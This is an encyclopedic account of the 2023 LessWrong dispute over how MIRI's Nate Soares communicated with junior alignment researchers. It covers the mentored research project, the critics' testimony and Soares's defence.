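# The 2023 LessWrong debate over Nate Soares's communication with junior alignment researchers

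## The mentorship at MIRI and how the dispute became public

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction. Nate Soares was its executive director until 2023, when he became its president. He also researches AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In autumn 2023, several people who had worked or talked with him described how those conversations had affected them. They posted on LessWrong, a public forum where many alignment researchers publish and argue, and Soares replied in the same thread. The debate was about how a senior researcher may treat junior colleagues and what he should tell them before they start.

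The dispute grew out of a retrospective on a disappointing research project. Thomas Kwa, an early-career alignment researcher, had spent a year at MIRI on a small team that Soares mentored. In September 2023 he discussed the year in writing with two other LessWrong users, and three teammates added their own accounts. The result, *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (2023), by Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, is the main record of what the team did. It relies entirely on recollection, but the members wrote their accounts in the month the project ended.

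### The project

Vivek Hebbar, Peter Barnett and Kwa started work in September 2022. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January 2023 from MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, and Jeremy Gillen followed in May. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and by Kwa's account none of the others had more than a year and a half of research experience.

Their first task was to characterise the "sharp left turn", Soares's hypothesis that an AI's capabilities may at some point generalise much further than its alignment. The system would become competent in situations far from its training, but the good behaviour its developers trained into it would not carry over. Kwa came to see the hypothesis as combining an observation with a forecast. The observation is that capabilities sometimes generalise further than alignment under certain conditions, such as when only a shallow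 overseer enforces the alignment. The forecast is that practical designs for very general AI will meet such conditions. Soares's original post on the subject had once seemed vague to Kwa. After a year he found it natural, but still thought it less than 80% likely to be basically true.

Barnett recalled that the team's aim drifted over time. The team first asked how existing alignment proposals fail and how to get around those failures. Its members then tried to understand Soares's own picture of the problem, which led them to study cognition in the abstract, meaning how an idealised agent pursues its goals. Soares later seemed to Barnett to think that studying cognition had been the goal from the beginning. Barnett did not remember it that way, and thought the team would have chosen better early work if it had known that this was the goal.

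They used deconfusion, research that tries to turn a vague conceptual puzzle into a question clear enough to work on. As Kwa described Soares's version, the researcher takes two conflicting intuitions, one that something is possible and one that it is impossible, and works through concrete cases and attempted proofs until the conflict resolves. In one exercise about free will, a driver passes a cliff without swerving. The driver felt able to swerve, but in a deterministic universe could not have done so. Kwa saw only an ambiguity in the word "could", and he never learned how Soares found pairs of intuitions worth pursuing.

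Gillen got further in his attempt to build the simplest possible model of an agent that could improve its beliefs about the world without changing what its goal meant. He used a Bayes net, a graph of variables and the probabilistic links between them, so that the agent could replace part of its world model with a more detailed one and leave the goal mostly unchanged. Barnett pointed out that such an agent apparently could not plan to gather evidence. To fix this, the agent had to model its own future planning, which raised new problems, and the cycle of fixes and problems continued for several rounds. Gillen found nothing new to the field this way, but he came to see why earlier researchers had worked so hard on agents that reason about their own reasoning.

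Soares met the team for about four hours a day during one week out of roughly every six. Assuming five-day weeks, that comes to about 170 hours a year, though a commenter in the later thread put the total above 200. This was a lot of a senior researcher's time, but the gaps between these weeks lasted more than a month. Kwa would have preferred a short meeting every week, but Soares said he would find that more taxing.

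The project also had secrecy rules. Soares kept most of his detailed models to himself because he thought they were close to insights that could speed up AI capabilities. As Kwa understood it, a team that was good at research could manage without them, and the odds of success were too low to justify the risk of sharing. The ideas Soares did share stayed inside a single "info bubble" unless he approved their release, while members could publish their own ideas at their discretion. In practice, members could hardly tell their ideas from his, since the point of the project was to absorb his way of thinking. They published little because they would first have needed a long conversation about which ideas had come from which. Soares remembered the agreement differently. In a comment under the dialogue, he wrote that he had set up the privacy obligations to be owed to Hebbar and Hebbar's own judgement,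 not to him, though he acknowledged that this had perhaps not been conveyed to the rest of the team.

### How Soares came to mentor the team

Kwa and his interviewers wrote the dialogue without consulting Soares and contacted him afterwards. On 27 September 2023 Kwa added Soares's reply to the end of it. Soares cautioned that he had only skimmed the dialogue and was remembering events from a year earlier. He said it lacked context, because he had never offered anyone a mentorship. By his account, Hebbar had asked his opinion of some attempts to think concretely about the sharp left turn, which Soares found unpersuasive but more concrete than most. Hebbar then suggested that Soares mentor him and some friends. Soares was happy to provide money but reluctant to provide much attention, and the two settled on intermittent attention, which Soares called a "sad/grudging shot". He wrote that without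 this background, much of what went badly would look like unforced error.

Soares explained the rest in the later thread, which a moderator collected as *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience*. He had meant to work with Hebbar alone and had given him a budget to hire others. Then Hebbar began asking whether one of his hires could join a call. Over some months, the calls became meetings where Soares sat in a room with the whole team and gave feedback on everyone's work. He never felt that he was taking on new people, so he did not tell them what working with him was like. He had assumed that Hebbar would tell them and had not checked, which he called silly in retrospect.

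Nobody on the team contradicted this outline. Kwa had joined knowing that Soares's time would be limited, and Barnett wrote that he had some sympathy for Soares, who had not really signed up to be a mentor and found a group of people expecting mentorship from him. Soares's reluctance explains the six-week rhythm and the loose direction well. It explains less about how the conversations went, which was the subject of most of the later complaints.

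### What the members said about working with him

Kwa's most serious observation was that Soares became visibly distressed and sad when he thought someone had misunderstood a point or taken a wrong approach. Kwa believed that this had "conditioned us to express less disagreement with him". Kwa had many objections to Soares's picture of the world, and guessed that Soares could have talked him out of about a third of them. But he was too afraid to raise them all, and expected that Soares would stop talking to him out of despair if he did. This silence made it harder for the team to learn how Soares thought, which was its purpose, because he could not answer objections he never heard and team members could not find out whether those objections were mistaken.

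Kwa also had smaller complaints. Soares would state a far from obvious view as if it were obvious and not really explain it. His analogies could be as confusing as they were helpful. For example, Soares argued that training an AI towards some property does not guarantee that the AI acquires it, just as one could train Kwa to predict Magnus Carlsen's chess moves and Kwa would still lose to grandmasters. Kwa reported feeling annoyed or angry about the year, but without much resentment. He thought Soares had acted rationally given his views and style.

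In the *Related Discussion* thread, Soares distinguished two states that made his conversations go badly. Frustration showed as agitation and a raised voice, and despair as visible hopelessness about the exchange. He wrote that the trouble with Hebbar's team had been despair, and that an onlooker would have seen him look pained, speak quietly, struggle for words, wander into parables and seem not to expect any of it to work. He could not recall getting frustrated with the team, though he granted that he might have forgotten some occasions.

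Barnett's recollection is hard to reconcile with this. In the same thread he wrote that Soares could "bulldoze" a conversation partner, the participants' word for overriding someone so forcefully that they stop defending their view. A team member would ask a question, perhaps a confused one, and Soares would reply with a long rant that left the member feeling stupid for having asked. Or he would mistake the question for a cruder one and answer that instead. Barnett conceded that the questions often did turn out to be confused, as one would expect when the work consists of finding out which questions make sense. But the feedback was cutting, and he believed that Soares could have given almost exactly the same feedback without making anyone feel bad. Barnett felt rough after bad days and extremely relieved after good ones. He and Soares may have been remembering the same conversations, since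 a speaker can deliver a long, discouraged monologue out of despair while a listener who cannot interrupt feels bulldozed.

Barnett was still grateful. He thought he had learned a view of the alignment problem that almost nobody outside MIRI holds, mostly from Soares, and that he would probably still join knowing how things went. He often found Soares fun and kind when they were not talking about alignment. He doubted that a warning would have changed anyone's decision to take part, but it would have let them prepare.

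Gillen wrote his account partly to counter the tone of Kwa's. He described his experience as strongly positive and said he had learned more in the previous six months than in any other part of his life. In the final months, Soares would review the team's research, show where it was going wrong and explain how to notice the same mistake next time. Gillen found this incredibly valuable, but he estimated that communication problems between Soares and the team had slowed the project about twofold. Hebbar wrote briefly that he was still pursuing a direction he had begun around the end of June 2023, and that it definitely would not have happened without Soares's mentoring.

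Timing probably explains some of the difference between these accounts. Barnett became fully aware of the difficulties in December 2022, during the first round of in-person meetings. Gillen arrived in May 2023, when the others could already tell him what to expect, and a month later Barnett noticed a marked improvement, as the team finally understood what Soares wanted from it. So Gillen had more notice than the founding members and missed the most confused months. Hebbar may also have had notice. Soares recalled a long walk during which he listed for Hebbar the ways working together might go badly. Hebbar remembered it too faintly to be sure, and deferred to Soares on the facts. Temperament mattered too, since Hebbar described himself as more at ease than Kwa with open-ended problems. Lucassen and Larsen do not speak in the dialogue, so the named testimony comes from four of the six members.

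### Why the team produced little

Judging by what they wrote, all four members had hoped for more from the project or expected to need more time, and Gillen and Barnett both called it a failure at solving alignment. The members either did not blame Soares for this or blamed him only in part.

Kwa blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual research method and the difficulty of communicating with him. The problem was also very hard. Useful directions had to be both tractable and relevant, and several times the team dropped one that wasn't both and learned very little from it. Kwa's rule of thumb was that people learn a skill by practising on tasks where they succeed at least half the time, and the team succeeded far less often. He wished someone had given them concrete computer science problems. Gillen found this odd, because a large part of what they had come to learn was how to make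 vague problems concrete, and he counted a number of successes at it.

Secrecy limited the outside criticism the team received. Towards the end, the team discussed its work with a researcher from outside the project, who raised enough problems that Kwa would have left sooner if he had heard them earlier. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for easy discoveries to be likely. Gillen, however, thought the secrecy rules were basically reasonable.

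An episode that both Kwa and Soares described shows how slow feedback and poor communication made each other worse. Frustrated by the lack of concrete problems, Kwa asked Soares what research he would approve of outside the main direction. They came up with two ideas: getting an interpretable system to solve Winograd schemas (sentences in which a reader needs common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to), and understanding how neural networks transfer style. Kwa worked on these on and off for a few months, made little progress and went back for advice. Soares then said he had never been very excited about either. Soares remembered saying at the start that he did not see how such a project would help, but that Kwa should go ahead if he thought he would learn something. The two accounts are compatible. Kwa mistook lukewarm permission for approval, and they met so rarely that the misunderstanding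 could last for months. Barnett thought that the team had often lost months in a similar way, on work that Soares did not consider promising, and that this was avoidable.

If Gillen's figure is right, the team could have done its year of work in six months with better communication. But no member claimed that the saved time would have led to a breakthrough, and Kwa was sure the team would not have done better without Soares, because nothing else would have set it apart from other junior researchers.

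### From a retrospective to a dispute

Kwa had hoped for a discussion of research, but the conversation turned to Soares himself after Raemon, one of Kwa's interviewers, remarked that people's inconvenient traits are often tangled up with their valuable ones, and that Soares was perhaps best treated as a more or less fixed resource. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who had come away badly discouraged from his own conversation with Soares, objected that this gave up on holding powerful people to ordinary standards of respect. Kurt Brown, who had worked on MIRI's operations staff, which runs the office and supports the researchers, then described Soares's anger over office chores. Brown had kept these memories to himself for more than five years and said Turner's comment had moved him to write. Soares replied at length to both, others joined in, and a complaint about one mentorship became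 a general argument about his conduct.

A LessWrong moderator then moved these comments to a separate post. Kwa felt that they were crowding out the subjects he cared about, such as whether secrecy slows research and how new researchers can stop floundering. The moderator also moved them because LessWrong's staff had chosen Kwa's dialogue for special prominence, which they normally avoid doing with posts about community politics, and the comments had turned the dialogue into such a post. People could take the argument in any direction in the new post, which the moderator called an escape valve.

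In 2023 Soares moved from executive director of MIRI to president, and Malo Bourgon, until then chief operating officer, became chief executive. The change was not a result of the thread, though it can look like one. MIRI had tried the arrangement from February and made it official in June, but was slow to announce it. One commenter in the thread was still urging MIRI to find a new executive director when another pointed out that Soares had already stepped down. Soares was head of the organisation for most of the project in which he mentored the team. MIRI said it made the change partly because the new titles matched long-standing practice, since Bourgon had handled much of the organisation's daily running for years while Soares concentrated on strategy and research. Soares agreed, and added that morale had been low and that he had seen few hopeful paths. He stayed on the board and kept a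 central role in setting strategy.

The main dates are these:

- **September 2022:** Hebbar, Barnett and Kwa begin the project.
- **December 2022:** The team holds its first in-person meetings with Soares.
- **February 2023:** MIRI begins its trial of Bourgon as leader.
- **March 2023:** Kwa goes down to a quarter of full time, having concluded that the project lacks concrete problems.
- **June 2023:** Bourgon officially becomes chief executive and Soares president.
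- **September 2023:** The project ends. Kwa and his teammates write the dialogue, and Kwa adds Soares's reply on the 27th.
- **7 October 2023:** The moderator's separate post appears, by the date in the list of links on the page of Kwa's dialogue.

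## The critics' case: serious harm that people did not expect

Alex Turner, whose comment helped turn Kwa's retrospective into a dispute, argued that conversations with Soares had badly hurt several people who had no idea this could happen, and that Soares had faced almost no consequences. He thought "bluntness" was the wrong word for the problem. Kurt Brown, who had worked in MIRI's office, supported him, as did Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who had managed many researchers. All three made their case in *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa’s MIRI Research Experience*.

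### Turner's conversation in July 2022

Turner and Soares talked one-to-one about alignment, in person, for about an hour and a half on 19 July 2022. Turner had admired Soares until then. By his account, he spent the first half trying to cooperate and felt steamrollered. In the second half he treated the talk as a contest and challenged claims he found shaky, and the two seemed evenly matched. According to his notes and emails, Soares kept saying that he had not yet ruled out some unflattering hypothesis about how Turner was reasoning. Soares said he did this because his politer statements were not getting through. Turner could no longer remember the hypotheses.

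Soares did not dispute the general picture. He wrote that an onlooker would have called him "visibly flustered, visibly frustrated", with a raised voice, and mean in some replies. Soares and Turner therefore largely agree about how Soares behaved, but it is less clear how the talk became so heated. Brown, a friend of Turner's who posts as KurtB, first wrote that he was scandalised on Turner's behalf. In October 2024 he edited that comment to say that he had since had several heated arguments with Turner, of a kind he never had with other friends, and now thought Turner might have contributed significantly to the escalation. He still found it entirely plausible that Soares had lost his temper with little provocation, and his overall view of Soares had not changed.

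The conversation ended Turner's enthusiasm for engaging with MIRI's circle and damaged his enthusiasm for alignment theory. More than a year later, he wrote that he would give up 10% of his liquid wealth to erase the conversation and its emotional effects. When a commenter suggested that people should learn to react less strongly to slights, Turner replied that he had often berated himself for minding a single chat so much.

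Turner accepted that Soares could not have known that he in particular would take it so badly. But he thought Soares had enough experience to know that someone who is unexpectedly harsh with many people will eventually hurt a few of them severely. This partly answers the objection that Turner was unusually sensitive, because the argument only requires that some people are. It also requires that Soares was harsh with many people, so its strength depends largely on what Turner found when he asked others.

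### The pattern Turner described

Turner said he spoke up mostly because he had spent months watching friends and colleagues get hurt. He mentioned an employee who dreaded meetings with Soares and people who had cried while discussing research with him. He said others wanted to speak out but had not yet done so. He named none of these people, so readers could not check his account. Another commenter reported that an intense conversation with Soares had brought even unusually thick-skinned people to tears. A third commenter found this very hard to believe, because they had known many people who cared deeply about their work and had never heard of a colleague affecting them that way.

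Turner also acknowledged that a non-trivial fraction of the current and former MIRI employees he had talked with had basically fine interactions with Soares. In comments posted after June 2025, he repeated that some of Soares's coworkers felt fine working with him, and said that about ten people had told him about their experiences. This many accounts can show that Turner's experience was not unique, but not how common it was.

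The lack of warning mattered most to Turner. He wrote that he would have been upset but not outraged if his own conversation had been an isolated incident, and somewhat less outraged if people had reported serious harm that they had expected. One commenter thought the alignment community already knew Soares could be difficult to talk to. Turner disagreed. He had worked in alignment and around the San Francisco Bay Area for years without knowing it, and some of the people he mentored at MATS had been considering approaching Soares without knowing it either. Soares had told Turner after their talk that he would warn people in future, but several later collaborators told Turner they had received no warning.

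Turner's wider complaint was about the people around Soares. He thought a community that accepted Raemon's view of Soares as a fixed resource would be easy for bad actors to exploit. He wanted people to respect Soares proportionately less when he was rude, as they would anyone else, though he did not ask anyone to banish him. He also thought people were counting Soares's talent twice. Their opinion of him already reflected it, so they should not use it again to offset each report of rudeness.

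Turner also argued, on practical grounds, that someone who wants to persuade people should not punish them for talking to him. He said he would have been more open to Soares's views if Soares had behaved even somewhat reasonably. Turner also got frustrated when people missed the point of his own research, as he suspected Soares had in their July talk, but he did not rant at them. The practical argument should matter even to someone who cares little about manners, because an alignment researcher came to discuss the problem that MIRI considers most urgent and left less willing to work on it.

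### Brown and the bicycle pump

Brown was a contractor on MIRI's operations staff from September 2017 to June 2018. He described several incidents that he said formed a pattern. Soares remembered only one of them clearly, which involved a bicycle pump.

Brown's manager had asked him to take on inflating bicycle tyres, and he was happy to. Soares complained a couple of times that his were still too soft. Brown asked whether there was a trick to the pump, which seemed harder to use than the ones he had owned, and Soares told him to use it in the straightforward way. Then Soares got a flat tyre on the road. When Brown saw him in the office kitchen later that day and started to say he was still having trouble with the pump, Soares snapped "Learn!" and stormed out. Brown took this as a sign of how little the organisation valued him. MIRI was ready to hire him full time, but he left, partly because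 of how Soares behaved.

Soares replied that Brown's stories sounded accurate. He apologised, said he had not meant to make Brown feel bad, and did not recall wanting him to quit. He also gave some context, which he said came from defensiveness. He said the operations staff had been offering to take small chores off everyone's hands, and that he had not gone around asking people to pump his tyres. He was frustrated when someone said they would do a job and then didn't, because otherwise he would have done it himself. On the day of the flat tyre, he had walked the rest of his commute and changed the tyre, and he was sweaty and running late. Brown's remark sounded to him like a request for forgiveness from someone who had neither watched a video about pumps nor asked his manager.

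Even so, Soares wrote that his outburst fell short of his own standards. He thought he should have gently said that he had no capacity for the conversation and that Brown should have it with his manager. But he doubted that this was emotionally realistic for someone like him. He felt trapped because people said he was almost yelling if he stayed and talked while frustrated, and storming out if he left.

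Brown did not accept that Soares was trapped. He thought Soares could have taken another thirty seconds to say that he was really unhappy, could not deal with this now, and wanted Brown to talk to his manager. Soares wished he had said nearly the same thing, but he and Brown disagreed about whether he had been capable of it.

Soares also had chances to repair things later. Brown remembered taking the bicycle to a shop, messaging Soares that it was ready and getting no reply. A day or so later they shared a lift in silence. Temperament is a weaker excuse here, because answering a message or apologising a day later takes much less self-control than restraining anger in the moment. Soares did later try to describe how Brown must have felt, including the stress of never knowing when Soares would become frustrated, and offered to hear more.

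The two accounts differ on some details. Brown thought a professional had replaced the tyre, but said he might be misremembering. Soares remembered changing it himself and using the same pump that day, which would suggest that the pump worked. Brown agreed that he might have been able to solve the problem alone, but he had maintained several bicycles and objected to the suggestion that he could not work a pump. More than five years had passed, and nobody in the thread could settle these points. The differences matter little to the complaint, since both men remembered the outburst and Soares's exit.

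Brown also worried that Soares's calm replies would mislead readers about how Soares had behaved in the office. When Brown got other MIRI researchers' lunch orders wrong, they had shown only mild disappointment, including some with no reputation for people skills. The founders of a start-up where he once worked had yelled at him, and he did not hold it against them. The company was in real danger of failing, and their behaviour never painfully violated his expectations. Objectively milder treatment at MIRI hurt more. He thought this was because everyone he respected praised Soares and explained away his flaws.

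The comparison supports Turner's claim that surprise makes the harm worse, but Brown did have some warning. He had seen or heard of a few frightening moments involving Soares as far back as 2015, and had given them little thought because he did not yet work at MIRI. He had also read Soares's inspiring blog and received some kindness from him. Scattered rumours did not prepare Brown for working there, so even though some people in the community knew about Soares's temper, newcomers did not necessarily know what to expect.

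### Steinhardt's argument from managing researchers

Steinhardt said he knew very little about MIRI's internal affairs. Based on what Kwa and Brown had written and his experience of other organisations, he was reasonably confident that the behaviour they described was far outside any norm he would endorse.

Steinhardt thought the damage would go beyond morale. Leaders get less useful feedback when people are afraid to oppose them, and he pointed to the idea of psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, disagree or admit error without being punished. The testimony of Hebbar's team fits this well. Kwa had kept objections to himself, and Barnett wrote that Steinhardt was "pretty correct" about psychological safety. Steinhardt also feared that staff would learn that they had no right to be respected or to set limits, and would carry that lesson into the rest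 of their lives. He gave no example of this, and none of the named witnesses described it happening to them.

Some commenters had defended Soares by pointing out that professors can be difficult too. Steinhardt could think of computer science professors with one or another of the traits Kwa described, but he thought a professor with all of them would be an outlier, even in a field that already tolerates difficult personalities. He would strongly warn students against working with such a person. Steinhardt, an experienced manager, had the impression that the behavior in Brown's account was at least a standard deviation worse. He would refuse to collaborate with someone who behaved that way, and would expect colleagues to have a serious talk with even a tenured professor who did, though he admitted that some departments might be too cowardly.

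Steinhardt had used yelling at staff as an example, and a commenter asked whether anyone had claimed that Soares yelled at them. Brown had not made that claim, and he had written that in another incident Soares did not exactly yell but was plainly hostile. Steinhardt's example was harsher than what Brown described, but fear can silence people without any shouting, so the point about feedback still holds.

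Steinhardt's other main claim was that such people can change. In the cases he had seen, the person seemed unwilling to change until there were clear consequences. After a period of outrage, the person made the changes and was usually better off, even able to think more clearly. If so, colleagues who tolerate the behaviour because the work is important are making a mistake even by their own priorities. Steinhardt therefore proposed that Soares, rather than the staff, should bear the consequences of his outbursts. A commenter who had struggled with anger since childhood argued similarly that the fear of losing a job and friends had kept their own outbursts in check, and that Soares's high status shielded him from that fear.

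The evidence for this claim is thinner. Steinhardt did not say how many cases he had seen or describe any of them, and people who never changed may have left before he could learn how things turned out. Soares also believed he had improved somewhat with practice before anyone criticised him publicly, and cited his work with Hebbar's team, in which he remembered no such frustration. Brown was sceptical of these self-reports. Even if they are accurate, they do not contradict Steinhardt outright, because private complaints such as Turner's may have been a consequence that Soares felt.

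### What studies of teams and supervisors add

Research on ordinary workplaces supports the claim about feedback. Amy Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Teams whose members felt safer showed more learning behaviour, such as seeking feedback and discussing errors, and also tended to perform better. This is the link Steinhardt had in mind. But the data are correlational, and a team may come to feel safe because its work is going well.

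*How Bad Are the Effects of Bad Leaders?* (Schyns and Schilling, 2013) is a meta-analysis of research on destructive leadership, including abusive supervision. Researchers define abusive supervision as a boss's sustained verbal or nonverbal hostility, short of physical contact. People under destructive leaders reported lower wellbeing, performed worse and were more likely to want to leave. Destructive leadership was most strongly linked to employees' attitude towards the leader, followed by counterproductive behaviour at work. In much of this research, employees rate both their boss and themselves. An unhappy employee may judge a boss more harshly, and a struggling employee may draw more anger, so the correlations cannot show how much of the harm the boss caused. Because the definition of abusive supervision requires sustained hostility, these findings are more relevant to Brown's nine or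 so months at MIRI than to Turner's single conversation.

Doctoral students are a closer match for junior alignment researchers. *Work Organization and Mental Health Problems in PhD Students* (Levecque et al., 2017) surveyed 3,659 of them in Flanders and found 32% at risk of a common psychiatric disorder, especially depression. Several factors were linked to that risk, including the supervisor's leadership style, job demands, and conflict between work and family. The survey could not isolate the supervisor's effect, and distressed students may judge their supervisors more harshly.

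These three studies make it more plausible that a frightening mentor harms people and hears fewer objections. They did not test whether difficult leaders improve once they face consequences, so Steinhardt's own experience remains the main evidence for that claim.

### Who spoke and who stayed silent

The witnesses in the thread were self-selected and not fully independent of one another. Turner and Brown were friends, Turner had talked with Brown in some detail about the pump, and Turner's comment had prompted Brown to write. People with pleasant memories of Soares had less reason to post under a string of complaints. Nobody counted the conversations that went well, so readers can't tell from the thread how often harm occurred.

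Some people may also have kept their complaints to themselves. Brown had stayed quiet because he feared trouble, doubted that people would listen and did not want to interfere with efforts to save the world. In his later comments, Turner argued that the alignment community is so small that people who criticise a powerful member can lose jobs, invitations and funding. He also wrote that readers tend to dismiss people who are visibly upset, even though people who have been mistreated are likely to be upset. He concluded that the community hears too few complaints.

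MIRI was better placed than anyone in the thread to find out, since it could have put the same questions to everyone who had worked with Soares. One commenter urged it to assess the full harm caused by his conduct. The commenter argued that such a small organisation was in serious trouble if its director had to avoid talking to most people and it had to hire staff for their tolerance of social pain.

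## The defence: differing norms, honest pessimism and the value of blunt experts

Soares apologised to Brown and had expressed regret to Turner, but he did not accept that he had broken the community's rules. In *Related Discussion from Thomas Kwa's MIRI Research Experience*, he rejected the idea that he found ordinary norms burdensome and had replaced them with others. He argued that people from many backgrounds now talk to each other and bring different rules of conversation, so when a conversation goes badly, each person has broken rules that the other considers basic.

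### Rules for talking and rules for repair

Soares thought that LessWrong's users share a broadly liberal internet culture and some basic standards of reasoned argument. Beyond that he saw little agreement, for example on which remarks count as jabs or whether people may show strong emotion, so he thought people rely on rules for repairing a conversation. If one person asks for a different style, the other should try it, object or suggest something else. If the conversation still isn't working, they should set the subject aside and work out together what is going wrong. He admitted that this is hard when emotions run high and often fails. He offered to go through particular conversations, explain which remarks had felt like jabs to him, and hear which ones had felt that way to others.

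Soares thought that, as the senior person, he was more responsible for making a conversation go well, and he said this was why he apologized afterwards instead of criticizing. He also granted that his emotional habits were fairly rare in the community, and that he might change his mind about its norms if everyone in the comments told him he was wrong.

The idea of differing communication norms was already familiar on LessWrong. *Communication Cultures*, a reference page on the site last edited in January 2022, covers clashes between people who interrupt and people who wait their turn, and between combative and nurturing styles of argument. Its editors think some of these cultures are probably better than others, so a clash of norms does not show that both sides' norms are equally good.

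Soares's later comments about the bicycle pump plausibly show such a clash. When a commenter complained that he never considered whether he had been wrong, Soares answered that he doesn't naturally think about who was wrong. He said he could readily believe that his outburst was unkind and that he should change, and also believe that Brown's approach to him was evidence against Brown's fitness for the job. Another commenter replied that other people do keep track of who is in the wrong, and that this affects how they hear Soares. He could allow for that without thinking the same way himself.

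Turner called Soares's claim to be within local norms "preposterous". He refused to debate individual norms because, in his experience, even a simple request to Soares, such as not to insult Turner's reasoning, led to a long and painful negotiation that ended when Turner gave up. This is a serious problem for Soares's view, because his rules for fixing communication problems depend on the unhappy person asking for a change, and junior people are the least likely to ask. Fear kept Kwa from raising some of his objections about research, and Soares himself reported that nobody had asked for any of the alternative formats in his written guide. His rules also allowed him to turn down the short weekly meetings Kwa would have preferred, which left the team with a format Kwa thought was bad for its work.

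Still, listeners did differ. One commenter found Soares about as respectful as Kwa, though by standards that the commenter called somewhat idiosyncratic.

### Frustration, despair and honesty about hope

Soares thought Turner had experienced his frustration and Hebbar's team had experienced his despair. He suspected the two problems were connected, since some people find it very painful to talk with someone who has lost hope in the conversation. But he mostly treated the frustration as a failing and defended the despair as honest. He thought the community had no settled rule for talking while visibly hopeless, because people hardly ever try it.

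Soares thought that academics avoid the problem either by lying to themselves or others about how much hope they have in something, or by being so modest about their own judgement that they see hope where he would see none. He was unwilling to do either. He added, half joking, that their other solution is to have feuds. He called himself a hermit and mostly avoided hopeless conversations, but he sometimes misjudged how hopeful he would be, tried a new approach that failed, or gave in to people who kept asking. This fits his account of how he drifted into mentoring the team.

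Soares offered only his own impression as evidence about academia, and there are obvious exceptions, such as journal referees, who regularly tell authors that a paper isn't worth publishing. His argument also doesn't distinguish doubts about research from doubts about a conversation. A junior researcher needs to know if a mentor thinks a project will fail. Seeing that the mentor expects the conversation to fail is much less useful, because it doesn't tell the researcher what to fix. Soares described himself with the team as pained and not expecting any of it to work, which sounds largely like doubt about the conversation. He could have been honest about that by saying once that he was struggling to get his point across.

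### Akash and the question of feeling heard

Akash, a LessWrong user who had dealt with Soares only a little, tried to work out which norms people were arguing about. Akash guessed that Soares met or exceeded the community's standards for honesty, concrete models and predictions, and admitting mistakes, but did less well at making people feel heard rather than dismissed, and at ordinary warmth. Soares replied that these sounded like personality traits the community admires, whereas communication norms are much more specific.

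Another commenter thought it would be unreasonable to require that people feel heard, because this can take a lot of effort unrelated to the purpose of the conversation. The commenter also thought some subjects hurt however the speaker handles them, such as whether people are making progress on the problem they have arranged their lives around. The commenter who put Soares's time with the team above 200 hours took a middle position, arguing that nobody can guarantee a listener never feels disrespected, but that a mentor who spends that long with a team should take some measures to keep its members from consistently feeling that way.

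Much of the disagreement disappears if the norm is about what speakers do. They cannot control whether someone feels heard, but they can avoid insults, let the other person finish and check what a question meant. Turner asked for this kind of norm, which Soares's answer to Akash does not address. Turner said he did not expect subtle mastery, only that people avoid being openly rude and aggressive without consent, and stay within two standard deviations of ordinary professional courtesy.

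Akash also thought that people can tell harsh truths respectfully. Academics, Akash wrote, often think each other's work is hopeless or deeply confused, say so honestly, and still leave each other feeling respected. Soares replied that this requires some hope that the conversation will make progress, and that it happens when the researchers already share concepts and background knowledge. This is probably his best argument. Hebbar's team spent months trying to learn how he saw the problem, and Barnett noticed that things improved once the team understood what Soares wanted. But mentors nearly always know things their juniors don't, so if only people who already understood each other could criticise respectfully, hardly anyone could teach respectfully.

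### Tam and Newt

Being polite can mean leaving out useful information. One commenter pointed out that a speaker can sound more respectful by avoiding sweeping claims, such as that someone is making the same error throughout a discussion. But the other person may need to hear that claim.

A commenter made up a short dialogue to show how this can happen. Tam, a junior researcher, proposes an idea about alignment. Newt points out a flaw, says it is an instance of a general problem, and loosely describes that problem. Tam changes the proposal to remove the flaw, but Newt says the general problem remains. Tam answers that the change seems to solve the concrete problem Newt stated. Tam doesn't see that there is a general problem, and thinks solving cases one by one would be a lot of progress.

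Newt then loses patience. He says they could continue like this for several more rounds, with Tam adding "gears and boxes" that make it harder to see that the problem is still there, and maybe Tam would eventually get the point. He asks Tam to skip ahead and generalise to the whole class of problem, or at least try, and Tam feels dismissed.

The commenter thought Newt could have been more graceful by explaining that he had been through many conversations like this, saying how much effort he was willing to put in, and using less confrontational body language. But the commenter thought Newt had not broken a norm and might be doing about as well as he could for now.

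Most of what Newt says is informative. Tam needs to know about the flaw, and that Newt thinks it is one case of a wider problem and expects more patches to fail the same way. The warning that extra parts can hide a flaw and the request to generalise are also useful. But Newt could drop the remarks about playing a game and eventually getting the point, along with any suggestion that Tam is adding parts in order to hide the problem. He could say that he expects each patch to leave the same problem in place and make it harder to spot, and ask Tam to describe the whole class before fixing another case. This would be shorter than his original answer and just as discouraging about the proposal.

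Newt also doesn't explain the general problem, though Tam has said it isn't obvious. He only predicts that Tam will see it eventually. Newt could give a second example that the patch doesn't cover, or a test that any real solution would have to pass. Kwa briefly named two such problems in the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues. He thought several of the team's proposals had failed because an AI might reflect on its own thinking, or because its concepts might stop meaning what its designers intended.

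A mentor may have a good reason not to explain everything, since the junior researcher may be there to learn how to find general problems. But in that case, a few rounds of patching may be part of the lesson. Gillen, for example, learned a lot from repeatedly patching his model of an agent.

### Does rare insight outweigh rudeness?

One commenter thought the community should put up with a lot of rudeness from exceptional people, because they are rare and trying to make them less rude might make them less productive. On an imaginary scale, the commenter would reward insight at least 30 times as much as they would punish rudeness. The commenter might still leave a rude person out of friendly gatherings or off their own team. They had barely interacted with Soares and did not claim he was exceptional or rude.

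Turner replied that this counts insight twice, since people already consider it when they form an opinion of a talented researcher. The 30-to-1 ratio is consistent with his point because it still gives rudeness some weight. Turner also asked how penalising rudeness would make anyone less insightful. The commenter replied that they had conflicting intuitions and agreed that people should get some warning about an intense colleague, but did not explain how anyone would become less insightful.

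The defence also depends on how hard it is to get the insight elsewhere. Barnett wrote that if MIRI's view of alignment was correct and a painful environment was the only way to learn it, the pain seemed worth it, but he was not convinced that the environment had to be so hard. A commenter was wary of the argument that the pain could be worth it, because groups that claim to be the only ones who understand something have a poor track record. If MIRI had a uniquely good way of framing the problem, the commenter thought, it could probably publish it safely and let others look for mistakes. Another commenter had got a fairly good grasp of MIRI's view from discussions MIRI published in 2021 and 2022, but Barnett thought it was very hard to learn from the public writing alone. Soares's time was therefore valuable, but other people could learn at least some of what he taught without the same conversations.

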